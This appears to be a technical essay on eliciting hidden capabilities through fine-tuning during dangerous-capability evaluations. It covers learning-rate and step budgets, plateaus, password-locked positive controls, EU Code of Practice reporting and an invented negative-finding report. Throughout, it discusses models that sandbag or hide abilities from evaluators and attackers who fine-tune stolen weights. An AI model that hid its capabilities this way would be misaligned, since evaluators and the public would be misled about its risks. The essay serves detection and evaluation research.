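The evaluator's goal also differs from the developer's. McGill University's *Regularization*, a chapter of course notes, explains that nobody can know the right penalty strength in advance. The developer tries several and keeps the one with the best accuracy on held-out validation data. This works because the developer wants to improve average accuracy on such data. Evaluators can also score held-out tasks, but they want to know the highest score the model could reach, and they don't have that figure to compare their results against.

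A toy model with two directions shows how a validation curve can mislead evaluators. Suppose the first direction has curvature 10 and governs the format of the answers, while the second has curvature 0.1 and governs a hidden ability. The weights need to move a distance of 1 along each. The loss starts at 5.05 and falls to about 0.045 after 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.001, a drop of 99.1%. At that point, the weights have moved only 4.9% of the way to the hidden ability. The next 500 steps lower the loss by less than a thousandth of its starting value, so anyone watching the curve would conclude that training had finished.

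The ability may show no sign in the meantime. When Le and colleagues overwrote a locked model's activations, accuracy stayed flat until the edit was about 60% complete. If the ability in this example has the same threshold, it appears after about 9,200 steps. A rule such as "stop when the validation score has not improved for 500 steps" would end the run long before that.

Sonthalia and colleagues mention recent work on grokking, in which a model first overfits and does badly on new examples, then improves only after prolonged training. This delay can happen in models as simple as linear regression.

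### Losses that are not parabolas

On a parabola, progress along each direction is fastest at the start and slows down steadily. An evaluator could in principle measure the early progress and work out how much was left. Real networks can behave in the opposite way, and it takes only two weights to show it. Let the model's output be the product $uv$, let the right output be 1, and start both weights at 0.01. The loss is $\tfrac12(1-uv)^2$. Near the start each weight's gradient is proportional to the other weight, which is tiny, so almost nothing happens at first:

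| Steps at a learning rate of 0.001 | Output (the right answer is 1) |
|---|---|
| 500 | 0.0003 |
| 2,000 | 0.005 |
| 4,000 | 0.23 |
| 5,000 | 0.69 |
| 6,000 | 0.94 |

The supposedly equivalent penalty for 2,000 steps is $a=0.5$. Minimising the loss plus this penalty on the movement of both weights gives an output of about 0.51, roughly halfway to the right answer, while the 2,000-step run gets only half of one percent of the way. The results differ because a penalty limits how far the weights can move, whereas a step limit restricts how long they have to move, and on a plateau nearly all of that time is spent leaving the starting point.

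Curvature also changes during training, so measuring it before the run would not be enough. *On the training dynamics of deep networks with L2 regularization* (Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari, 2020) cites several studies in which curvature changes rapidly in large networks, with the lowest curvature close to zero after a small number of steps. The paper's theory of very wide networks with an L2 penalty predicts that performance peaks and then declines, which does not happen in linear models with the same penalty.

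The analogy also assumes that a short distance in the weights means a small change in behaviour. But some networks are scale-invariant, so doubling all their weights moves them a long way without changing any output. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari note that in such networks an L2 penalty centred on zero is equivalent to a learning rate that grows exponentially, which is very different from a shorter run.

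Small changes to the weights can also have large effects on behaviour, as they did when Greenblatt and colleagues unlocked their models and in the later phase of Wang and colleagues' run on harmless data. An evaluator who knows only how far the weights have moved can't tell how much the model's behaviour has changed.

### The same product of rate and steps, with different results

The derivation used plain gradient descent, in which weights move slowly along flat directions because the gradient there is small. Adam divides each weight's gradient by that gradient's recent size, which removes much of the difference in speed between flat and steep directions. Suppose two weights have curvatures of 10 and 0.1 and don't interact. With Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, each moves by about 0.001 per step, or about 0.5 after 500 steps. If each weight started 5 away from its optimum, both have covered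 about 10% of the distance, a result that no single penalty strength gives.

This helps an evaluator when a hidden ability depends on a few weights that the rest of the task hardly uses. It helps less when the flat direction combines many weights that also contribute to steep directions, because the steep gradients then set the scale for all of them. In either case, an evaluator using Adam learns nothing by converting a summed learning rate of 0.005 into a penalty of 200.

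The link also fails when steps are large enough to overshoot the optimum. With a curvature of 25, taking 500 steps at a learning rate of 0.001 reaches the optimum, while taking five steps at 0.1 ends 7.6 times as far from it as the starting point, even though the learning rates sum to 0.5 in both cases.

A direct test would keep the product of learning rate and steps fixed and change how the run reaches that product. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) ran something close to this test in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, while trying to improve a disappointing result. They put a secret password in a model's system prompt and told the model never to reveal it. Unlike in a password-locked model, the password unlocks nothing. An evaluator can estimate the worst leak across a large set of prompts by extrapolating from the riskiest cases in a small set. Schwarzer and Niekum fine-tuned the model to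 make that forecast more accurate.

With Qwen3-0.6B the training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60. Their first run on Qwen3-8B achieved only 1.44, so they tried larger budgets:

| Steps | Learning rate | Rate × steps | Reduction in squared forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.00001 | 0.002 | 1.44 times |
| 600 | 0.00001 | 0.006 | 6.1 times |
| 200 | 0.00003 | 0.006 | 16.1 times |

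The last two rows have the same product of rate and steps, but tripling the rate worked better than tripling the steps with each of the three random seeds (7.8 against 3.6, 18.1 against 9.6 and 22.4 against 5.0). The product is therefore not all that matters. Batch size also made a difference. In a further run at the higher rate, again with 200 steps, each update used 8 passwords instead of all 33, and the factor rose to 34.0.

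This evidence is only suggestive. It comes from only three seeds, and the runs at the higher rate also refreshed their list of high-risk prompts every 20 steps instead of every 5, so the learning rate was not the only change. The experiment also measures the accuracy of a forecast, which may respond to training differently from a hidden capability.

Schwarzer and Niekum attribute most of the error that remained after the disappointing first 8B run to its training budget, and they warn against extrapolating from that run to larger models. Someone who saw only the factors of 60 and 1.44 might have inferred that the method stops working as models grow.

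### The best case for the analogy

The parabola may be least misleading for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, and when the changes are small enough, the network's output changes almost in proportion to them. Training such a network on squared errors is therefore close to linear regression, which is the case the theorems cover.

In *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-Tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-Random Initialization*, Sun and Raskutti (2026) make this argument rigorous for simplified versions of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They want to explain why two to five epochs of fine-tuning are usually enough. They prove that if the network is wide enough and the learning rate small enough, the fine-tuned model equals the pretrained model plus a linear correction, with an error that shrinks as the network gets wider.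 If training then stops at the right time, the average squared error on new inputs is, with high probability, at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of fine-tuning examples, so quadrupling $N$ halves the bound.

Experiments on ordinary deep networks also provide some support. Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari trained image classifiers with L2 penalties of many strengths and counted the steps each needed to come within 0.5% of its best accuracy. With plain gradient descent on random batches, the number of steps was roughly inversely proportional to the product of learning rate and penalty strength, across six powers of ten. Learning rate, steps and penalty therefore trade off against each other in these networks, much as expected from the formula $a=1/(rT)$. But the classifiers were trained from scratch, with a penalty centred on zero, so the result doesn't show that a short fine-tuning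 run and a penalty around the pretrained weights find the same abilities.

Sun and Raskutti's theory gives little support to a *fixed* budget, although it explains why a few epochs are often enough and is a good reason to start with a few. Their stopping time depends on the training inputs, the noise in the answers, and how far the pretrained model is from the function it should learn. An evaluator testing for a hidden capability doesn't know that distance, and measuring it is close to the purpose of the test. Choosing 500 steps before seeing any data is like choosing a penalty strength without a validation set, which is poor practice.

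The bound also applies to average error, which can stay low even if an ability that matters for one input in a thousand is missing entirely. The theory assumes that the gap between the pretrained model and the target has a particular mathematical form, which lets the linear correction close it. This assumption fails if an ability takes a larger change to uncover, as in the example with two weights.

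When Lewkowycz and Gur-Ari compared penalties on a fixed budget, training every network for the same number of epochs, the results were misleading. Below a certain strength, weaker penalties appeared to hurt accuracy. The harm disappeared when they trained networks with weaker penalties for proportionally longer, up to 5,000 epochs where about 300 is usual.

Within the near-linear regime, the analogy still supports two useful inferences. First, as long as the steps are small, a longer run covers at least as much of the way in every direction, so a failure after 50,000 steps rules out more than a failure after 500. Second, a run may test only some directions, because plain gradient descent covers 95% of the way only where the curvature is above about $3/(rT)$, which is 6 for the 500-step run. A negative result is therefore evidence about changes that the training data strongly favoured, but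 almost no evidence about other changes, which are not necessarily noise.

Success is easier to interpret. If an ability appears after a run that could barely change the weights, the model probably had most of it already. Recovering performance by training only a hundred weights is good evidence of a latent ability for the same reason. An evaluator who wants this kind of evidence can explicitly penalise distance from the pretrained weights and train until the penalised loss stops falling, continuing long enough to get past any plateau. The penalty then limits how far the model can change, so the evaluator doesn't have to limit the number of steps for that purpose.

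## How should an evaluator set the budget and report a negative result?

Developers who sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commit to elicitation that is at least state of the art, but the code doesn't quantify that effort. (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI.) Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says the safety chapter concerns only the limited number of companies with the most advanced models. The code lists fine-tuning as one suitable technique. At minimum, evaluators must match the elicitation abilities of the people who might misuse the model and test it with tools and scaffolding like those it will have in use.

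Under the code, evaluation teams should have enough computing power for long runs and repeats, access to the model version with the fewest safeguards, and engineers who can find bugs or refusals that lower the scores. The code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. By comparison, OpenAI limited METR's review of the gpt-oss tests to improvements it could make in 14.

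Developers must also send the EU's AI Office a report on each model. The reporting rules, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, cover how the developer elicited the model's capabilities, what resources the evaluators had, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Neither these rules nor the appendix on elicitation mentions learning rates, step counts or the number of configurations. A developer who made a single 500-step run could describe it in one sentence, and the AI Office would have to ask for the rest. The office would have a reason to ask, because under the code's definition of reproducibility, one way to show it is to share the elicitation techniques with the office.

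The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers disclosed with the code's standard. It covers models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, which newer ones have since replaced. The measures it records include flexible token limits in cybersecurity tests and results over five attempts in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. These give the model more chances to answer but don't change its weights. Even a developer that fine-tunes on a large scale may not disclose the budget, as when OpenAI published its work on gpt-oss without the learning rate or step count.

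Companies also have their own frameworks. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 has sections on risk reports and on the timing and access that external reviewers get. At Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe a test in which the developer's own staff try to misuse the model. They call it naive to conclude that outsiders can't cause real harm just because the staff can't cause simulated harm, since a bad actor may put in much more effort than the developer. To compensate, they give their red team advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards. Red teaming can show how difficult it is to reach a dangerous capability, but they consider the link between that difficulty and the overall risk a subject for further research, so how much effort is enough remains an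 open question.

The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes how the UK government's evaluators set a baseline, run a pilot study, and share negative results as well as positive ones. They also consider how much skill and computing power different malicious actors have. Their listed techniques are prompts, tools, repeated attempts, scaffolding and groups of model instances that criticise each other. The list omits fine-tuning, although researchers from the institute took part in the auditing games that relied on it. NAAIMES (2026), guidance for third-party evaluators from an international network of government bodies that includes the UK, also covers elicitation.

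The most practical advice on what to do with a model that still fails is older. METR (2024), in its guidelines on elicitation, recommends at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting as an agent. Evaluators then read the transcripts of failed attempts on a development set of tasks and sort the failures:

- *Spurious* failures, such as refusals or badly formatted answers, have little to do with ability, and a small fix removes them on nearly every task. The evaluator fixes them or counts the attempt as a success.
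- *Real* failures, such as wrong reasoning about a difficult concept, have no obvious fix. The evaluator tries to train them away on the development set and accepts those that remain on the test set.
- *Tradeoffs* are failures where a fix for one task may cause problems on another. The evaluator can fix them during the test, or fix them on the development set and accept what remains.

Oak's unreadable tool calls would count as a spurious failure under this scheme. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and called its recommendations informed guesses.

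### Whose budget should the evaluator match?

The EU code's standard of matching misuse actors is a good starting point, but an evaluator must convert it into money and computing time. The code's glossary has one usable figure. It defines the outside attackers relevant to security as groups roughly comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to one million euros on an operation. The definition wasn't written for elicitation, but a group that could steal a model's weights might have a similar amount to spend on fine-tuning them.

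Suppose such a group spends a quarter of its money on computing. At two euros per processor-hour, it can buy 125,000 hours. If one fine-tuning run on a large model occupies 64 processors for ten hours, that is enough for 195 runs. An evaluator who makes one run of the same length trains the model for as long as the attacker does in each run, but tries only one configuration. If one configuration in fifty would bring out the capability and both choose at random, the evaluator has a 2% chance of finding it and the attacker has a 98% chance.

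The relevant actor also depends on how people will get access to the model. If the developer publishes the weights, the actor is anyone with the money to fine-tune it. If the developer sells fine-tuning as a service, customers can only choose among the settings it offers. If users can only send prompts, an attacker would have to steal the weights before fine-tuning them.

These limits change with time. Redwood Research points out that a developer's team probably can't match the entire machine-learning research community, which keeps publishing better methods. If the model stays on secure servers, the developer can repeat the evaluation as methods improve and restrict access if the scores become worrying. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so the budget should allow for cheaper computing and better techniques later, or the developer should leave a safety margin. In its example protocol,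 METR (2024) adjusts the measured score for further elicitation effort before comparing it with a danger threshold. METR (2024) also roughly estimated this margin using agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, but those models are too old for the estimates to be much use today.

If the worry is sandbagging, evaluators can't set the budget only by what an actor would spend, because a model that hides an ability from them might use it later without any further fine-tuning. The budget has to be large enough to overcome the model's underperformance, and positive controls give the best evidence that it is.

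### From a spending limit to a set of runs

An evaluator can turn the spending limit into a set of fine-tuning runs as follows. The numbers are examples for LoRA, and other methods need different learning rates.

1. **Write the plan down before training.** It should contain the learning rates, run lengths, tasks and rules for discarding a run. Otherwise the evaluator can stop searching when the score is convenient. Carro, Burnell and colleagues, in *PREP-Eval*, propose a protocol for registering and reporting evaluations in this way.
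2. **Vary the learning rate by at least a factor of ten.** The best rate differs between tasks and methods, and a poor one can hide an ability. Four rates of 0.00003, 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001 cover a factor of 33, and any rate in that range is within a factor of two of one of them. If the highest or lowest rate gives the best score, the evaluator should extend the range.
3. **Choose run lengths on a logarithmic scale, each with its own schedule.** Lengths of 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 steps cover a wide range for little extra work, because all five add up to only 1.44 times the longest. Each run needs its own warm-up and decay, since a checkpoint from a long run is no substitute for a short run.
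4. **Measure general capability after every run.** This separates a model that can't do the dangerous task from one that training has damaged. The plan could exclude any model that loses more than a tenth of its general score. If the low rates change nothing and the high rates do damage, the evaluator needs to try rates in between.
5. **Plot the budget curve.** For each run length, this is the best score among the undamaged models. A curve that is still rising at its right-hand end means that the budget was too small.
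6. **Double the longest run.** The evaluator trains for 20,000 steps at the two best rates and checks whether the score moves.

This plan has 22 configurations. With three random seeds for each, it comes to 66 runs and 292,800 steps.

The plan varies only the learning rate and the run length, so the report also has to state the other limits. If the evaluator can vary one more of them, the training data is probably the best choice, because Hossain and colleagues gained more from extra examples than from a wider search over settings.

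### How much a flat curve proves

Zloczower and colleagues trace the doubling check to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), in which Carlini and colleagues discuss attacks that alter a model's input to fool it. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting the attack's success against the number of iterations and checking that doubling the iterations doesn't raise it. They argue that there are few realistic situations in which an attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000. The same reasoning applies to fine-tuning once an attacker has the weights, because the attacker decides when to stop.

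If the score rises after doubling, the smaller budget was clearly insufficient. An unchanged score is harder to interpret, partly because of noise. Suppose a model solves 12% of 200 test tasks. The standard error is 2.3 percentage points for one score and about 3.3 for the difference between two, if the errors are independent, so the evaluator could easily miss a true rise of six points. Giving both models the same tasks usually helps, and so does averaging over seeds, but the evaluator should still report how large a rise the test could have detected, not only that the score did not change.

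A curve can also stay flat for a while and then rise. In the earlier example with two weights, doubling the run from 500 to 1,000 steps raises the output only from 0.0003 to about 0.0007. If the test marks each answer right or wrong, the model scores zero both times and seems to have reached its limit, although a few thousand more steps bring it close to the right answer. Zloczower and colleagues sketch the same shape for safeguards that leave the model on a nearly flat stretch of the training loss, with a steeper stretch beyond it. They present this only as one possible mechanism.

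The doubling check can only find a rise that begins before the doubled run ends. Suppose an evaluator has trained for 10,000 steps and thinks a hidden rise could begin anywhere from there to 10 million steps, with each factor of ten equally likely. A run of 20,000 steps would catch the rise only 10% of the time, and a run of 100,000 steps a third of the time. If the evaluator can do only one longer run, that run should be well over twice the original length.

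An evaluator can get an earlier warning by recording the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer, instead of counting correct answers, and plotting it on a logarithmic scale. In the two-weight example, the output more than doubles between 500 and 1,000 steps, which would be clear on such a plot even though the test score stays at zero. A rising probability doesn't prove that the ability exists, since the model may just be learning the format. But it is a good reason to continue a run that the evaluator would otherwise have stopped because the test score was flat.

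### What positive controls add

A budget curve shows how one model responded to training, but not whether the same procedure would have found a hidden ability if there had been one. To test that, the evaluator runs the complete protocol on positive controls, which are models known to hide a capability. METR's guidelines suggest running the whole evaluation on a password-locked model and verifying that the lock doesn't affect the final score, although in 2024 METR didn't think this needed to be a firm requirement.

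The plan first has to define a successful detection, for instance closing at least 80% of the gap between the control's locked score and its ceiling. Let $d$ be the protocol's detection rate, the chance that it succeeds on a randomly chosen control. If the controls are independent, the chance of succeeding on all $n$ of them is $d^n$. The 95% lower bound is the value of $d$ for which this chance is only 5%:

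$$d_{\text{low}} = 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For five successes out of five, the bound is 55%, because a protocol that finds only 55% of hidden abilities would still succeed on all five controls one time in twenty. For 20 out of 20, the bound is 86%.

The bound also affects how worried an evaluator should be after a negative result. Suppose they thought beforehand that there was a 20% chance that the model was hiding the ability, and suppose that a model without the ability always fails the test. If the detection rate is $d$, the chance that a failing model is hiding it is

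$$\frac{0.2(1-d)}{0.2(1-d)+0.8}.$$

The last column uses the lower bound for $d$, which is the cautious choice. The rows with a failed control use the corresponding exact binomial bound.

| Controls recovered | Lower bound on the detection rate | Remaining chance of a hidden ability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 19% |
| 4 of 5 | 34% | 14% |
| 5 of 5 | 55% | 10% |
| 19 of 20 | 78% | 5% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 3% |
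| 59 of 59 | 95% | 1% |

One successful control leaves the evaluator almost where they started, although a failure on it would have been informative.

The calculation treats the suspect model as another random draw from the same population as the controls, and it usually isn't. Le and colleagues' grafting method succeeded on all eleven password-locked models but failed on their circuit-broken model. By the formula, the eleven successes give a lower bound of 76% on the method's success rate, but that bound applies only to password-locked models.

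The controls may not be independent either. If an evaluator makes 20 of them with five locking methods, and all models locked the same way respond the same way, the evaluator has only five independent observations, and the bound is 55% again. In that case, adding locking methods helps more than adding models locked the same way. The evaluator also has to set some controls aside for testing. If they chose the learning rates because those rates unlocked five of the models, success on those five no longer counts as evidence.

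An evaluator can't lock an ability behind a password if the model doesn't have that ability. If a model seems unable to write exploits, the evaluator can lock its ordinary programming skill instead, or lock a different model that can write exploits. Either way, the control differs from the case being tested. Naturally hidden abilities might differ even more, because they may not depend on anything like a password.

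Controls that underperform on every task can't show whether the protocol would catch a model that underperforms on only one. In an example from Redwood Research, the evaluator trains on five of ten dangerous tasks, and the model underperforms on just one of the other five. At least some controls should therefore hide a single narrow skill, as Oak did.

### A negative finding, written out

"The model does not have the capability" claims more than any of these tests can support. A negative finding can instead describe what the evaluators tried and what happened. Here is an invented example for a model whose developer plans to publish the weights:

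> Fine-tuning raised Model M's score on 200 software-exploitation tasks from 6% to at most 13%, averaged over three random seeds. The developer treats 40% as dangerous. The evaluators based the budget on a group that could spend €250,000 on computing. They trained LoRA matrices of rank 64 on all linear layers, using 4,000 correct solutions in batches of 16. They tried peak learning rates of 0.00003, 0.0001, 0.0003 and 0.001, and runs of 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 steps, each with its own warm-up and cosine decay. They then trained for 20,000 steps at the two best rates, for a total of 66 runs, including repeats. The best scores, from the shortest runs to the longest, were 7%, 9%, 11%, 12%, 12% and 13%. The evaluators cannot rule out a true rise of about seven points from the last doubling of steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, runs of 3,000 steps or more reduced the model's general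 capability by over a tenth, so the evaluators excluded them. The same protocol recovered a hidden programming skill in 19 of 20 control models with five kinds of lock. It failed on one, whose lock scrambles its activations. If the control models count as independent, the detection rate for similar locks is at least 78%, with 95% confidence. The finding does not cover abilities hidden in ways that the controls do not represent. The evaluators did not try reinforcement learning, more examples or runs longer than 20,000 steps. They know of no easy change that would greatly improve the score. They will repeat the tests in six months, or sooner if better elicitation methods appear.

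ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government, advises evaluators to give readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. In this example, a reader can see that the score stayed far below the danger level even after allowing for noise. They can also see that a second team with the same money would probably learn more from RL than from another set of learning rates.

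The statement about easy changes comes from METR's guidelines, which ask evaluators to declare that they don't expect another team to improve the test score significantly. Evaluators don't have to rule out that someone trying 100 strategies would find one that works. Ideally, another team later tries to beat the result. The six-month limit follows the EU code, which generally requires developers to update the report on their most capable models at least that often, and also when evaluation methods improve materially.

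Sometimes the margin is so small that the confidence interval includes the danger threshold. If the safety argument requires 95% confidence, METR's example protocol then gives the evaluator two options. They can repeat all the tasks until the interval lies below the threshold, correcting for the choice of when to stop, or they can treat the model as above the threshold. Repeating the tasks reduces only the noise in the score, so it can't correct for a wrong learning rate.

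Evaluators have less reason to keep detailed fine-tuning settings secret after a negative result, because settings that failed to bring out a dangerous ability give an attacker very little. When fine-tuning has succeeded, it is reasonable to worry that publishing the settings could help an attacker, and the EU code lets developers remove sensitive details from the public summary.

### What to cut when the sweep is too expensive

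The training itself may be cheaper than it sounds. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for every token. If a model uses 100 billion weights per token and each batch has 32,000 tokens, one step takes about 48 seconds on a processor that performs 400 trillion useful operations per second. All 292,800 steps would take about 3,900 processor-hours, or just under $8,000 at two dollars an hour. Larger models or less efficient software would cost more, but this is still a small amount for a frontier developer.

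Testing the trained models can cost far more. If each of the 200 tasks is a long attempt by an agent and costs five dollars, testing one model costs $1,000 and testing all 66 costs $66,000. Twenty positive controls could add another $1.5 million. The evaluator can save much of this by starting each control with the cheapest runs and stopping as soon as one recovers the ability, because the protocol has succeeded on that control. A negative finding on the suspect model still requires every run in the plan.

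RL is more expensive still, because the model has to attempt tasks throughout training. At five dollars an attempt, a run with 32,000 graded answers, the number Greenblatt and colleagues used in expert iteration, would cost $160,000. A wide sweep of such runs is hard to justify, but an attacker with a million dollars could afford only six, so an evaluator who wants to match that attacker doesn't need to try more than that.

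An evaluator who has to try fewer settings could run all four learning rates for 1,000 steps, then use two of them in fresh runs of 10,000 and 20,000 steps. This reduces the plan from 22 configurations to eight. It cuts testing by nearly two thirds but training by only a third, because the long runs account for most of the steps. Dropping the long runs would save more, but only they can find a late rise. A high learning rate can do best at 1,000 steps and damage the model at 10,000, so one of the two rates should be lower than the one that did best in the short runs.

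An evaluator can use smaller models from the same family to find software errors and narrow the range of learning rates. O'Neill and colleagues found that one LoRA rate suited models of very different sizes, which suggests that the range may transfer to the larger model. However, the number of steps may not transfer. Schwarzer and Niekum's training worked well on a model with 0.6 billion weights, but the same method needed a larger budget on one with 8 billion. A small model may also lack the dangerous ability, so its failure is weak evidence about the large one. The final runs, and at least some of the controls, need to use a model of the size under test.

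How far to cut the budget also depends on the stakes. One principle of the EU code is that scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk. If a model scores 2% on tasks where 40% would be dangerous, and its developer will keep the weights on secure servers, a few learning rates and one long run may be enough for now. If the model scores 30% and the developer is about to publish the weights, the full sweep is worth the compute, because nobody can reverse a mistaken release.
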